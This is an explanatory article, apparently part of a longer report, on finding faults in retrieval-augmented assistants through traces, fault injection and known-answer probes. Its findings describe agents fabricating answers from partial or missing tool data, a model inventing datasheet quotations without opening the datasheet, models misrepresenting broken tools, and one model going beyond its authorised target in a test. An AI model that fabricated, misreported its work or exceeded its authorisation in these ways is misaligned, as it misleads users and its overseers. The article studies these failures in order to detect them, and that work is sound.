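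One of these prompts, the *evidence flow check*, is especially useful for refusals. The language model lists the facts needed to answer the question and looks for each one along the pipeline:

| Where the needed fact appears | Stage under suspicion |
|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks that the reranker excluded | Reranker |
| In the chunks given to the generator, but not in the answer | Generator |

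A fault in one stage can cause symptoms in another, so a single measurement doesn't settle the matter. RAGLog has a separate classifier for each stage, trained on labelled runs, that uses the measurements from all stages. Each classifier takes a weighted average of the probabilities from three statistical models:

P(stage is faulty) = ⅓ × logistic regression + ½ × boosted trees + ⅙ × randomised trees

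If the three models gave 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50, the result would be 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.68. RAGLog flags the stage if the result reaches the stage's threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that worked best on the training runs while flagging at most 10% of healthy stages.

### Accuracy by stage

Naveed and colleagues built a data set of 3,134 runs from five open-source pipelines: RAGFlow, LightRAG, Quivr, Onyx and Verba. The questions came from Natural Questions, from MS MARCO (questions typed into the Bing search engine) and from DragonBall, which covers generated documents on finance, law and medicine. The main test used 1,500 runs without deliberate faults. At least one stage was faulty in 551 of them, and 202 of those still ended in a correct answer.

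For comparison, the researchers gave two coding agents the raw logs and the same fault definitions. Claude Code ran the same Haiku model as RAGLog, and OpenAI's Codex ran the stronger GPT-5.5. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged stages that were faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty stages the tool flagged. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect tool.

| Stage | Faulty | RAGLog precision | RAGLog recall | RAGLog F1 | Claude Code F1 | Codex F1 |
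|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 42 of 600 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Embedder | 10 of 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retriever | 227 of 1,500 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Reranker | 62 of 900 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Generator | 329 of 1,500 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All stages | 670 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The coding agents missed more than half of the faulty stages but raised fewer false alarms, flagging about 1.5% of healthy stages compared with RAGLog's 4.6%. RAGLog's lead was largest for the rewriter and the generator. The three tools were close for the retriever, so a coding agent would work nearly as well for an operator who only wants to know whether the search missed the evidence. RAGLog was still the cheapest, at about half a US cent per question, compared with 1.1 cents for Claude Code and 3.7 cents for Codex.

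The overall scores were much closer on deliberately injected faults, at 0.84 for RAGLog, 0.80 for Claude Code and 0.82 for Codex. Injected faults, such as a query cut in half, may be easier to spot in a log than natural ones.

In a smaller trial, the coding agents received RAGLog's common record instead of the raw logs. This cut Claude Code's cost by about two thirds, but Claude Code still found only 15% of the generator faults, compared with 74% for RAGLog. The language-model checks contribute most to this advantage. Without them, RAGLog's overall F1 on natural faults fell from 0.73 to 0.45.

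False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. RAGLog flagged at least one stage in 84% of the faulty runs and in 13.6% of the healthy ones. More than a third of the test runs were faulty, so 78% of the flagged runs contained a fault. If only 5% of runs were faulty and the rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce 42 correct flags and about 129 false ones, so about a quarter of the flags would be right.

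The scores also depend on labels that no human checked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the test runs using reference answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. The two models agreed on 94% of the decisions, but they agreed less reliably on the rewriter and embedder. RAGLog's F1 fell to 0.67 on a pipeline that was not in its training data, and that score is probably a better guide for an operator with a different system.

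### Refusals and empty retrieval

Naveed and colleagues describe two refusals that look alike to the user. In the first, an invented example, an employee asks how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot replies that the documents don't contain this information. The log shows that the generator received a chunk with the number of days but did not use it. The second comes from a LightRAG run in which the researchers had removed the evidence from the search results. The system replied that it didn't have enough information about a company's cash flow. RAGLog attributed the failure to the retriever because none of the retrieved chunks contained the figure.

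These cases show how the method works, but the accuracy figures don't show how often it succeeds on refusals. The generator's score combines wrongful refusals with unsupported claims, incomplete answers and other faults. Empty retrieval has no separate score either. The closest test withheld the supporting chunks from 60 searches but left the other chunks in place. Across all runs with injected faults, RAGLog found 82% of the retriever faults, and 75% of its retriever flags were correct.

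Like the detectors that Chandradevan and colleagues tried, RAGLog can't distinguish a missed document from one that never existed. If a user asked about a rule that nobody had written, the evidence flow check would point to the retriever, just as it did for the cash flow figure. The test gives little evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers built the collections for two of the three question sets around documents that contained the answers. They also replaced 36 questions whose answers the documents did not support.

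Naming a stage is also only the start of a diagnosis. In the invented trace above, the embedder received the right text but used the wrong model. RAGLog's embedder checks examine the text, so it would probably attribute the fault to the retriever. Its common record for a search holds the query's embedding and the retrieved chunks but has no field for filters, status or index version. The proxy logs status codes, but none of the checks uses them. An operator would have to check the raw calls and the deployment records to find the model mismatch.

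Complete outages are probably rare in the data, because the researchers repeated any recording session in which a question had no answer or an expected stage was missing from the log. Simple code should handle those cases before RAGLog runs, since interpreting a 503 error doesn't require a language model.

### When a rule replaces the model's verdict

Some systems check the model's answer and, if it fails, replace it with a refusal that the model didn't write. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how often this happened in a fact-checking system.

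For each claim, the system searches for evidence and gives up to eight passages to a *judge*, here a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. The judge decides whether the passages support or refute the claim and labels each passage's stance on it. A program then applies four validation rules. For example, a "supported" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge labeled as supporting. If a verdict fails a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information", which is also what the judge outputs when it abstains.

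The researchers saved the verdict before and after this step for 293 claims. They first used small collections that contained little besides the evidence chosen by human annotators, so the search almost always succeeded. Even so, 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted ended as "not enough information". In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the annotated evidence, so a better search would not have helped:

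| Origin of the "not enough information" verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge abstained | 15 | 45% |
| A validation rule replaced the judge's verdict | 18 | 55% |

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". Five of the 18 replacements followed this pattern, and in all five the judge's marks on the passages indicated the right verdict.

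Another eight came from a rule for claims about what somebody said. Words such as "declared" trigger the rule, and a second model call then checks who made the statement and when. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the rule treated "states" as a verb. Across all 293 claims, the rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

An operator who saw only the final answers would conclude that the judge abstained too often and might look for a model that abstains less. That model could reduce the judge's 15 abstentions, but the faulty trigger would still withhold correct verdicts. The four rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 in the set of 100 real-world claims.

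The shares depend on the model and the rules. When ten models judged identical passages without the rule on reported speech, validation caused only 85 (18%) of 476 such verdicts. The researchers had not checked whether those passages contained all the evidence, so some of the models' abstentions may have been justified.

Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. This table covers all wrong results on claims with annotated evidence, including wrong verdicts as well as abstentions:

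| What happened to the annotated evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The judge received all of it | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

With the full collections, the main weakness moved from the steps after the search to the collection and the search itself. An operator who had tested only with the small collections would have tried to repair the wrong part. For the real-world claims in the full collections, the researchers could check only whether the search had reached the cited web pages. Even when it had, the judge may not always have received the relevant text. A missing page also doesn't prove what caused an error, because another page may have contained the same evidence.

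The study also gives a reason to save the model's replies instead of trying to reproduce them later. The researchers ran one configuration twice, sending the judge identical requests for all 293 claims with the model's randomness turned off. The judge still returned a different verdict for 20 of the claims. So if an operator repeats a refused question and gets an answer, the search may not have caused the change.

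### Checking which tools ran

A trace can also show that a step never happened. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found such a case while choosing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon. The service extracts values, such as a sensor's maximum supply current, from electronic component datasheets. One Qwen model passed the accuracy check on every item without opening a datasheet.

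The software required the model to answer in a fixed data format. On that model's server, this requirement blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model could only answer in that format without calling any tools. It gave the right values but invented quotations from the datasheet. The accuracy check compared only the values, so it missed the fault, which a person found by reading the trace.

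Ye and Lin turned this into two rules that use only the record of tool calls. One flags a run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet. The other flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used full-text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look. They tested the rules on 25 items by withholding one group of tools at a time from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

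| Runs | Number | Flagged by scoring the answer | Flagged by the tool record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation tools withheld | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Search and table tools withheld | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ordinary runs with correct answers | 207 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment's design guaranteed the contrast in the first two rows. The researchers planted these faults by withholding the tools that the rules check for, so the rules had to flag all 50 runs. They also set each answer to a known correct value, so scoring the answer could not flag any. The lack of false alarms in the 207 ordinary runs is more informative, but those runs cover only the same 25 items. If each item counts as one independent test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

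The rules miss any run in which the agent calls the tools but they return the wrong content. In another 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, every tool call returned either empty content or text from another component's datasheet. The models answered in only 8 of these runs, and all 8 answers were wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet and two from the model's memory. A separate check, which searches the correct datasheet for the agent's quotation, flagged all 11 wrong-datasheet runs that contained a quotation.

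Ye and Lin tested answers, but the same trace can be used to check refusals. If an assistant replies that the documents don't contain a rule and the trace contains no search, the reply has no basis. This check would catch the Azure refusal that Gaonkar reported, which came with an empty list of search queries. It would miss a refusal that followed a timed-out search, so the operator also needs the status of each call.

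### Did the agent search everywhere it should have?

A trace can also show whether a search was thorough enough to support a verified negative, such as "We have no refund period for enterprise customers". *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test framework whose Silence track covers such claims. A typical question is whether anyone wrote a postmortem, a report on what went wrong, after a certain customer complaint. The test data contain no such report, so "no" is correct, but the agent gets full marks only if its trace shows that it searched every place where the report should have been. An agent that searched only the ticket system and not the postmortem archive would lose marks.

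By default, GroundEval bases 30% of the score on the answer and 70% on the record of the search, so a correct "no" from an agent that never searched would earn at most 0.30. It doesn't use a language model for scoring, so the same trace always gets the same score. Flynt argues that a judge who sees a plausible answer can easily overlook a missing step. In one case study, the agent never retrieved the document its answer depended on, yet two language models gave the answer at least 0.85, while GroundEval gave it 0.

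The test only checks the places on its list. The software drafts that list from a recorded run, and a person then reviews it. If the run skipped the contract templates and the reviewer doesn't notice, later agents can skip them too and still get full marks.

A list of completed searches also has to exclude the ones that failed. Suppose the company's rule could be in any of three places, and the trace of the assistant's answer contains the following:

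| Place | Search | Status | Results | Supports "we have no such rule"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy folder | Ran | Complete | 0 | Yes, for this folder |
| Sales handbook | Ran | Timed out | 0 | No |
| Contract templates | Did not run | None | None | No |

Checking which places the agent searched would show that it never searched the contract templates. Catching the timeout also requires checking the status of each search. With this trace, the assistant can truthfully say that it found no enterprise refund rule in the policy folder, that the handbook search failed, and that it has not searched the contract templates.

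## Breaking components on purpose and probing with known answers

An operator can use a trace to explain a failure after it happens. A tester can use fault injection to find out beforehand what an assistant will tell users when its search breaks. Once the assistant is in service, the operator can ask it questions with known answers to detect an outage before a user complains.

### From live services to a broken calculator

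Engineers have long injected faults into hardware and software to see how the rest of the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces one form of this practice, *chaos engineering*, to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its own live systems to test their resilience. Such tests usually measure whether the service recovers. A test of an agent should also check whether it describes the failure correctly to the user.

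*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a faulty calculator. The researchers had replaced a digit, changed the size of the number or flipped its sign, and the models saw no error message. Most models did much worse with this calculator than with none, because they tended to copy the wrong result. A short warning that the tool can make mistakes helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

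Gupta's benchmark injects timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses into longer tasks, such as booking a flight. A program then checks the final state of the booking system. Agents with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for agents that also reflected on their mistakes. This check suits bookings, but an agent that reports a failed booking gets the same zero as one that invents a confirmation number.

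### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures the two separately. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, in areas such as file systems, share trading and travel booking, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, the software injected a single fault and then let later calls work normally. One type of fault returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing. A separate model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

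| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three faults with an error message almost equally often (91.3% overall), even though these faults require different responses. The error message therefore seems to matter more than the kind of fault. When a value arrives without an error, an agent's complaint is weak evidence that the value is wrong, because a complaint is only about 2.2 times as likely for a wrong value as for a right one (58.8% vs. 26.8%).

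Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices vary. A tester who expected every faulted run to match a single clean run would blame the faults for much of this ordinary variation. When faulted runs were compared with repeated clean runs, only the missing tool clearly made recovery less likely.

The 60.4% for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only changes to the simulated environment. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it leaves the database unchanged. An assistant that answers questions produces only a reply, so a test of its final state would miss the error.

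Instructing two Claude models to check the result of every call did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The warning in the calculator experiment had a different effect, possibly because those models had only one output to judge, while the agents here were in the middle of a longer task. Reasoning models' fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of the standard versions from the same families. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often.

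### Fabrication and a monitoring model

In the test environment of Kaynar and colleagues, agents work with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault. Each task had another route to the answer, so an agent could succeed despite the fault. These are the results of 2,100 runs:

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
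| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a test that counts only correct answers would rate them as similar. The "honest failure" category includes runs that ended without any answer, so the label is generous.

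The type of fault made an even larger difference. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs in which a tool returned partial data, compared with 6.1% when a database was locked. In one example, an agent added up a sales table that was missing half its rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, because the agent accepts the faulty data without questioning it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

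The researchers then added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agents. After a visible error, it reviews each step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. Before the final answer goes out, three checks in ordinary code and one by the monitor follow:

- If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the retrieved rows.
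- The code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
- The monitoring model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

After an objection, the agent may revise its answer once, so the answer isn't blocked outright. An earlier version only asked the monitoring model whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

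With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of the gain may come from a stronger model advising weaker ones. The two Llama agents improved most, while Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and its fabrications fell by 6.9. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps.

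It helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because no visible error triggered it. The code checks can't catch the $32,000 either, since it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A search that skips a failed shard would cause the same problem. Instructing the agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall, but not with partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

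### Replaying one fault at a time

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that developers can use to run a similar test on their own agent. It records a normal run, including every tool response, then runs the agent again with the recorded responses and changes exactly one of them. If the developer adds a fix, a third run repeats the same fault to check whether the fix works.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on ten scenarios for each of twelve faults. Four of the faults were security attacks. The other eight gave these results:

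| Fault | Average passes out of 10 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | 10, 10 |
| Server error | 9.4 | 8, 10 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 5, 10 |
| Timeout | 8.6 | 3, 10 |
| Two tools contradict each other | 5.2 | 3, 7 |
| Outdated value | 5.0 | 4, 6 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 1, 8 |
| Empty result without an error | 4.2 | 1, 9 |

To pass the empty-result scenarios, an agent had to treat an empty result as missing information, not as proof that nothing exists. DeepSeek passed nine of the ten scenarios, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini each passed one. The choice of model therefore strongly affects how often an agent that receives an empty list wrongly reports that nothing exists, although ten scenarios are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

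How well the remedies worked depended just as much on the fault. Automatic retries raised Llama's passes from 3 to 10 for timeouts, but only from 1 to 2 for empty results. All the remedies together raised its passes to 7 for empty results, but to only 6 for timeouts. A developer who adds a remedy for one fault should therefore repeat the tests for the others.

Retries also raised Llama's passes for denied permissions from 3 to 10, but this probably overstates how much they would help in production. The tool changes only one response, so a repeated call gets the original successful response. In production, an account that lacks permission usually still lacks it when the call is repeated. Kaynar and colleagues modelled this by making their permission faults persist, and agents found a correct answer in only 6.6% of those runs.

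A fault-injection test can also fail silently if the fault never takes effect. Two of the faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* depended on the agent calling a particular tool and occurred in only 71% and 74% of the planned trials. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, often because the original result had only one row. The test software should record whether the agent received altered data, because otherwise a run without a fault could count as a successful recovery.

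### Broken-tool tests at OpenAI

AI developers also break tools to test their own models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes earlier models that invented information when a tool such as web browsing was unreliable. During training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task. In later tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning version misrepresented what had happened in 11% of replies, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3.

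This is a large improvement, but the test resembles the training. Guo and colleagues found a much higher rate of concealment for GPT-5 when it could not read a file and often had to answer in a fixed format. The format may explain part of that gap. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes a test in which the images that the questions refer to are missing:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
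|---|---|---|
| Every browsing call returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

The rate for broken browsing tools hardly changed, but GPT-5.2 was much more likely to answer questions about images it had never received. OpenAI attributes this partly to strict format instructions, such as to output only a whole number, which the model followed instead of abstaining. A developer who ran only the browsing test would have missed the change. That test also covers only signalled failures, so it doesn't test how GPT-5.2 responds to an empty list returned with a success status.

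OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a different kind of test. The company took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write the last reply again, and estimated how often it was deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the same kind of evaluation. These evaluations show how common a behaviour would be in ordinary use, but a rare fault barely affects the overall rate. If tools failed in 1% of conversations and the model misreported every failure, the rate would rise by only one percentage point. Developers still need to cause faults deliberately to measure how the model behaves when tools fail.

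Other tests cover related problems. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an evaluation that checks whether the model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs. Agents can also work around obstacles. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result doesn't measure whether a model honestly reports a broken tool.

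### A pair of questions for a running system

Fault injection can show how an assistant will behave during an outage, but it can't detect one in progress. To do that, the operator can run a known-answer probe and a knowledge-gap question side by side.

Suppose the operator of the company assistant adds a short document to the index, stating that the Tarnfield cabinet has inventory number 58213. The cabinet doesn't exist, and the number appears nowhere else. Every few minutes, software asks the assistant two questions:

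- Known-answer probe: "What is the inventory number of the Tarnfield cabinet?"
- Knowledge-gap question: "What is the inventory number of the Tarnfield desk?"

No document mentions a Tarnfield desk. The questions are otherwise almost identical, so the search will probably find the cabinet document for both, and the model must not use it to answer the desk question. The fact is invented so that the model can't answer from memory when its search fails. A random guess at a five-digit number would be right about once in 100,000 attempts.

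The earlier example assumed that a healthy system refuses 5% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones, and that a system in an outage refuses 90% of both. If the two replies are independent, the four combinations occur this often:

| Known-answer probe | Knowledge-gap question | Healthy | Outage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | 76% | 9% | If the number is right, the search works and the model declines when it should |
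| Answer | Answer | 19% | 1% | If the number is right, the search works, but the model answers without evidence |
| Refusal | Refusal | 4% | 81% | The search may have failed, or the model may have become too cautious |
| Refusal | Answer | 1% | 9% | The model may be missing the evidence and inventing answers |

Software should compare the reply with the known answer, 58213, because an answer given during an outage will be wrong. A match shows that the search, the filters and the model all worked for this question.

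An outage typically produces two refusals, but a healthy system can produce them too. If outages take up 1% of the time, two refusals raise the probability of an outage to about 17%, compared with 15% for a refused known-answer probe alone. The knowledge-gap question adds little here because healthy and broken systems both usually refuse it. Its purpose is to check the model. If the operator switches to a model that answers everything, the result in the second row of the table will become much more common, and the operator will know that users may get invented answers instead of refusals in the next outage.

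### How many refusals should trigger an alarm

A refused probe is stronger evidence than an ordinary refusal, which had only about a 7% chance of coming from an outage. An outage makes the refusal of a known-answer probe 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, each refusal multiplies the odds of an outage by 18, provided that the probes are independent. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the odds after n refusals are 18ⁿ to 99:

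| Refused probes in a row | Odds of an outage | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

Suppose the software asks three different known-answer probes every five minutes, or 288 rounds a day. A healthy system refuses all three with a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125. That gives 288 × 0.000125 = 0.036 false alarms a day, or about one in 28 days. In an outage, the system refuses all three with a probability of 0.90³, or 73%. More sensitive rules produce many more false alarms:

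| Rule for an alarm | Outages detected per round | False alarms from a healthy system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one refusal | 99.9% | 41 a day |
| At least two refusals | 97.2% | 2 a day |
| Three refusals | 72.9% | 1 in 28 days |

The strict rule misses 27% of outages in the first round. If the outage continues, the chance of detecting it rises to 93% after two rounds and 98% after three. A two-minute outage coincides with a round only 40% of the time, so the chance of an alarm is about 29%. Faults that recur in short bursts may need more frequent probes.

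The 98% also depends on how common outages are. If they took up 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year, the probability of an outage after the same three refusals would be only 37%. An operator of such a reliable system might repeat the round before waking an engineer.

Counting only refusals is risky with a model that seldom refuses. If its search failed, it might give three invented numbers without setting off the alarm. Counting every reply without the correct number as a failed probe is safer, because practically every probe would then fail in a complete outage. But the probe questions have to be easy. In the earlier test-set example, the healthy system refused 5 of 100 answerable questions and got another 10 wrong. If known-answer probes failed at the same 15% rate, this rule would cause almost one false alarm a day.

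### When probes fail together

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the probes are independent, meaning one probe's result doesn't affect the chances of the next. Gupta makes the same point about multiplying success rates across repeated agent runs.

The extreme case is a system that always gives the same reply to the same question. If it mistakenly refuses a probe once, it will refuse it all three times, so the second and third refusals add no information and the probability of an outage stays at 15%. Asking three different questions about three documents is better than repeating one, but they can still fail for a shared reason.

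Suppose the software asks all three probes in one conversation, and an early refusal sometimes leads the model to refuse the rest. If the model refuses all three in 1% of rounds, and each probe's overall refusal rate is still 5%, the strict rule produces almost three false alarms a day instead of one in 28 days. After three refusals, the probability of an outage is about 42% instead of 98%. Starting a new conversation for each probe removes this cause of linked refusals.

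Dependence can also hide real outages. The 90% refusal rate could mean that the broken system refuses any given question 90% of the time, or that it always refuses 90% of questions and always invents answers to the other 10%. In the second case, 27% of randomly chosen sets of three questions would contain at least one that the system never refuses. An operator using such a set would never get an alarm from the strict rule, however long the outage lasted. Changing the questions between rounds and counting wrong numbers as failures both help.

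### Covering shards, filters and permissions

A known-answer probe tests only the route to its own document. Suppose the index has five shards and one fails. If the three probe documents are on different shards, at most one of them is missing. Even if one is missing, the probability that the system refuses all three probes is only 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. The strict rule that works well for a complete outage would almost never detect this fault.

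The operator therefore needs a separate group of probes for each shard. With three probes per shard, the strict rule detects the loss of any shard 73% of the time in each round. Five groups also cause five times as many false alarms, or about one every five to six days. The software can instead start with one question per shard and ask the second and third only if the previous one is refused. A healthy system then needs about 1.05 queries per shard in each round instead of 3, with the same detection and false-alarm rates if the replies are independent.

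Other parts of the system require their own probes:

| Part | Suitable probe | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | A question that shares few words with the document | An index built with a different embedding model |
| Filter | A question that makes the assistant apply the "enterprise" filter | A filter value that matches nothing |
| Permissions | The same question from an ordinary account with access and from one without | A filter that blocks permitted documents or shows forbidden ones |
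| Updates | A document whose number changes every day | An index that still holds yesterday's version |

The name "Tarnfield" would be a poor choice for the first row. In a system that combines embeddings with word matching, the rare word could be enough to find the document even if the embeddings were useless. A distinctive document can also pass a filter test that an ordinary document might fail. In pgvector, a document about an invented cabinet would usually stay among the 40 nearest candidates because few others resemble it, while consumer refund terms could still push the enterprise refund rule out of those 40. Some probe documents should therefore resemble the ordinary documents around them, even though a healthy system may miss them more often.

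Permission probes must go through the same access checks as a user's question. If the probes use an administrator's account, they may bypass the filter that blocks everyone else and pass while employees get refusals. Probes from an account without access should be refused.

A bank could keep a test account with a known balance in its own systems, but an operator can't add invented records to another company's API. To test an outside contact database, the operator would have to choose a query that returns a large and fairly stable number of records. An empty result would then trigger the alarm, and so would a sudden jump to the size of the whole database, which could mean that the API has stopped applying a filter.

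### Measuring the error rates

The 5% and 90% in these calculations are invented, and each operator has to measure the real values. Operators can measure the healthy rate by running the probes while other checks confirm that the system works. A trial of 100 probes is too small, because if 5 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 11%, the strict rule would cause a false alarm about every two and a half days instead of every 28.

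Measuring the failure rate during an outage requires fault injection. In a test copy of the system, the operator can stop the index, disable one shard, load the wrong embedding model or send a filter value that matches nothing, and run the probes under each fault. If the trace confirms that a fault took effect but every probe still passes, the probes don't cover that fault.
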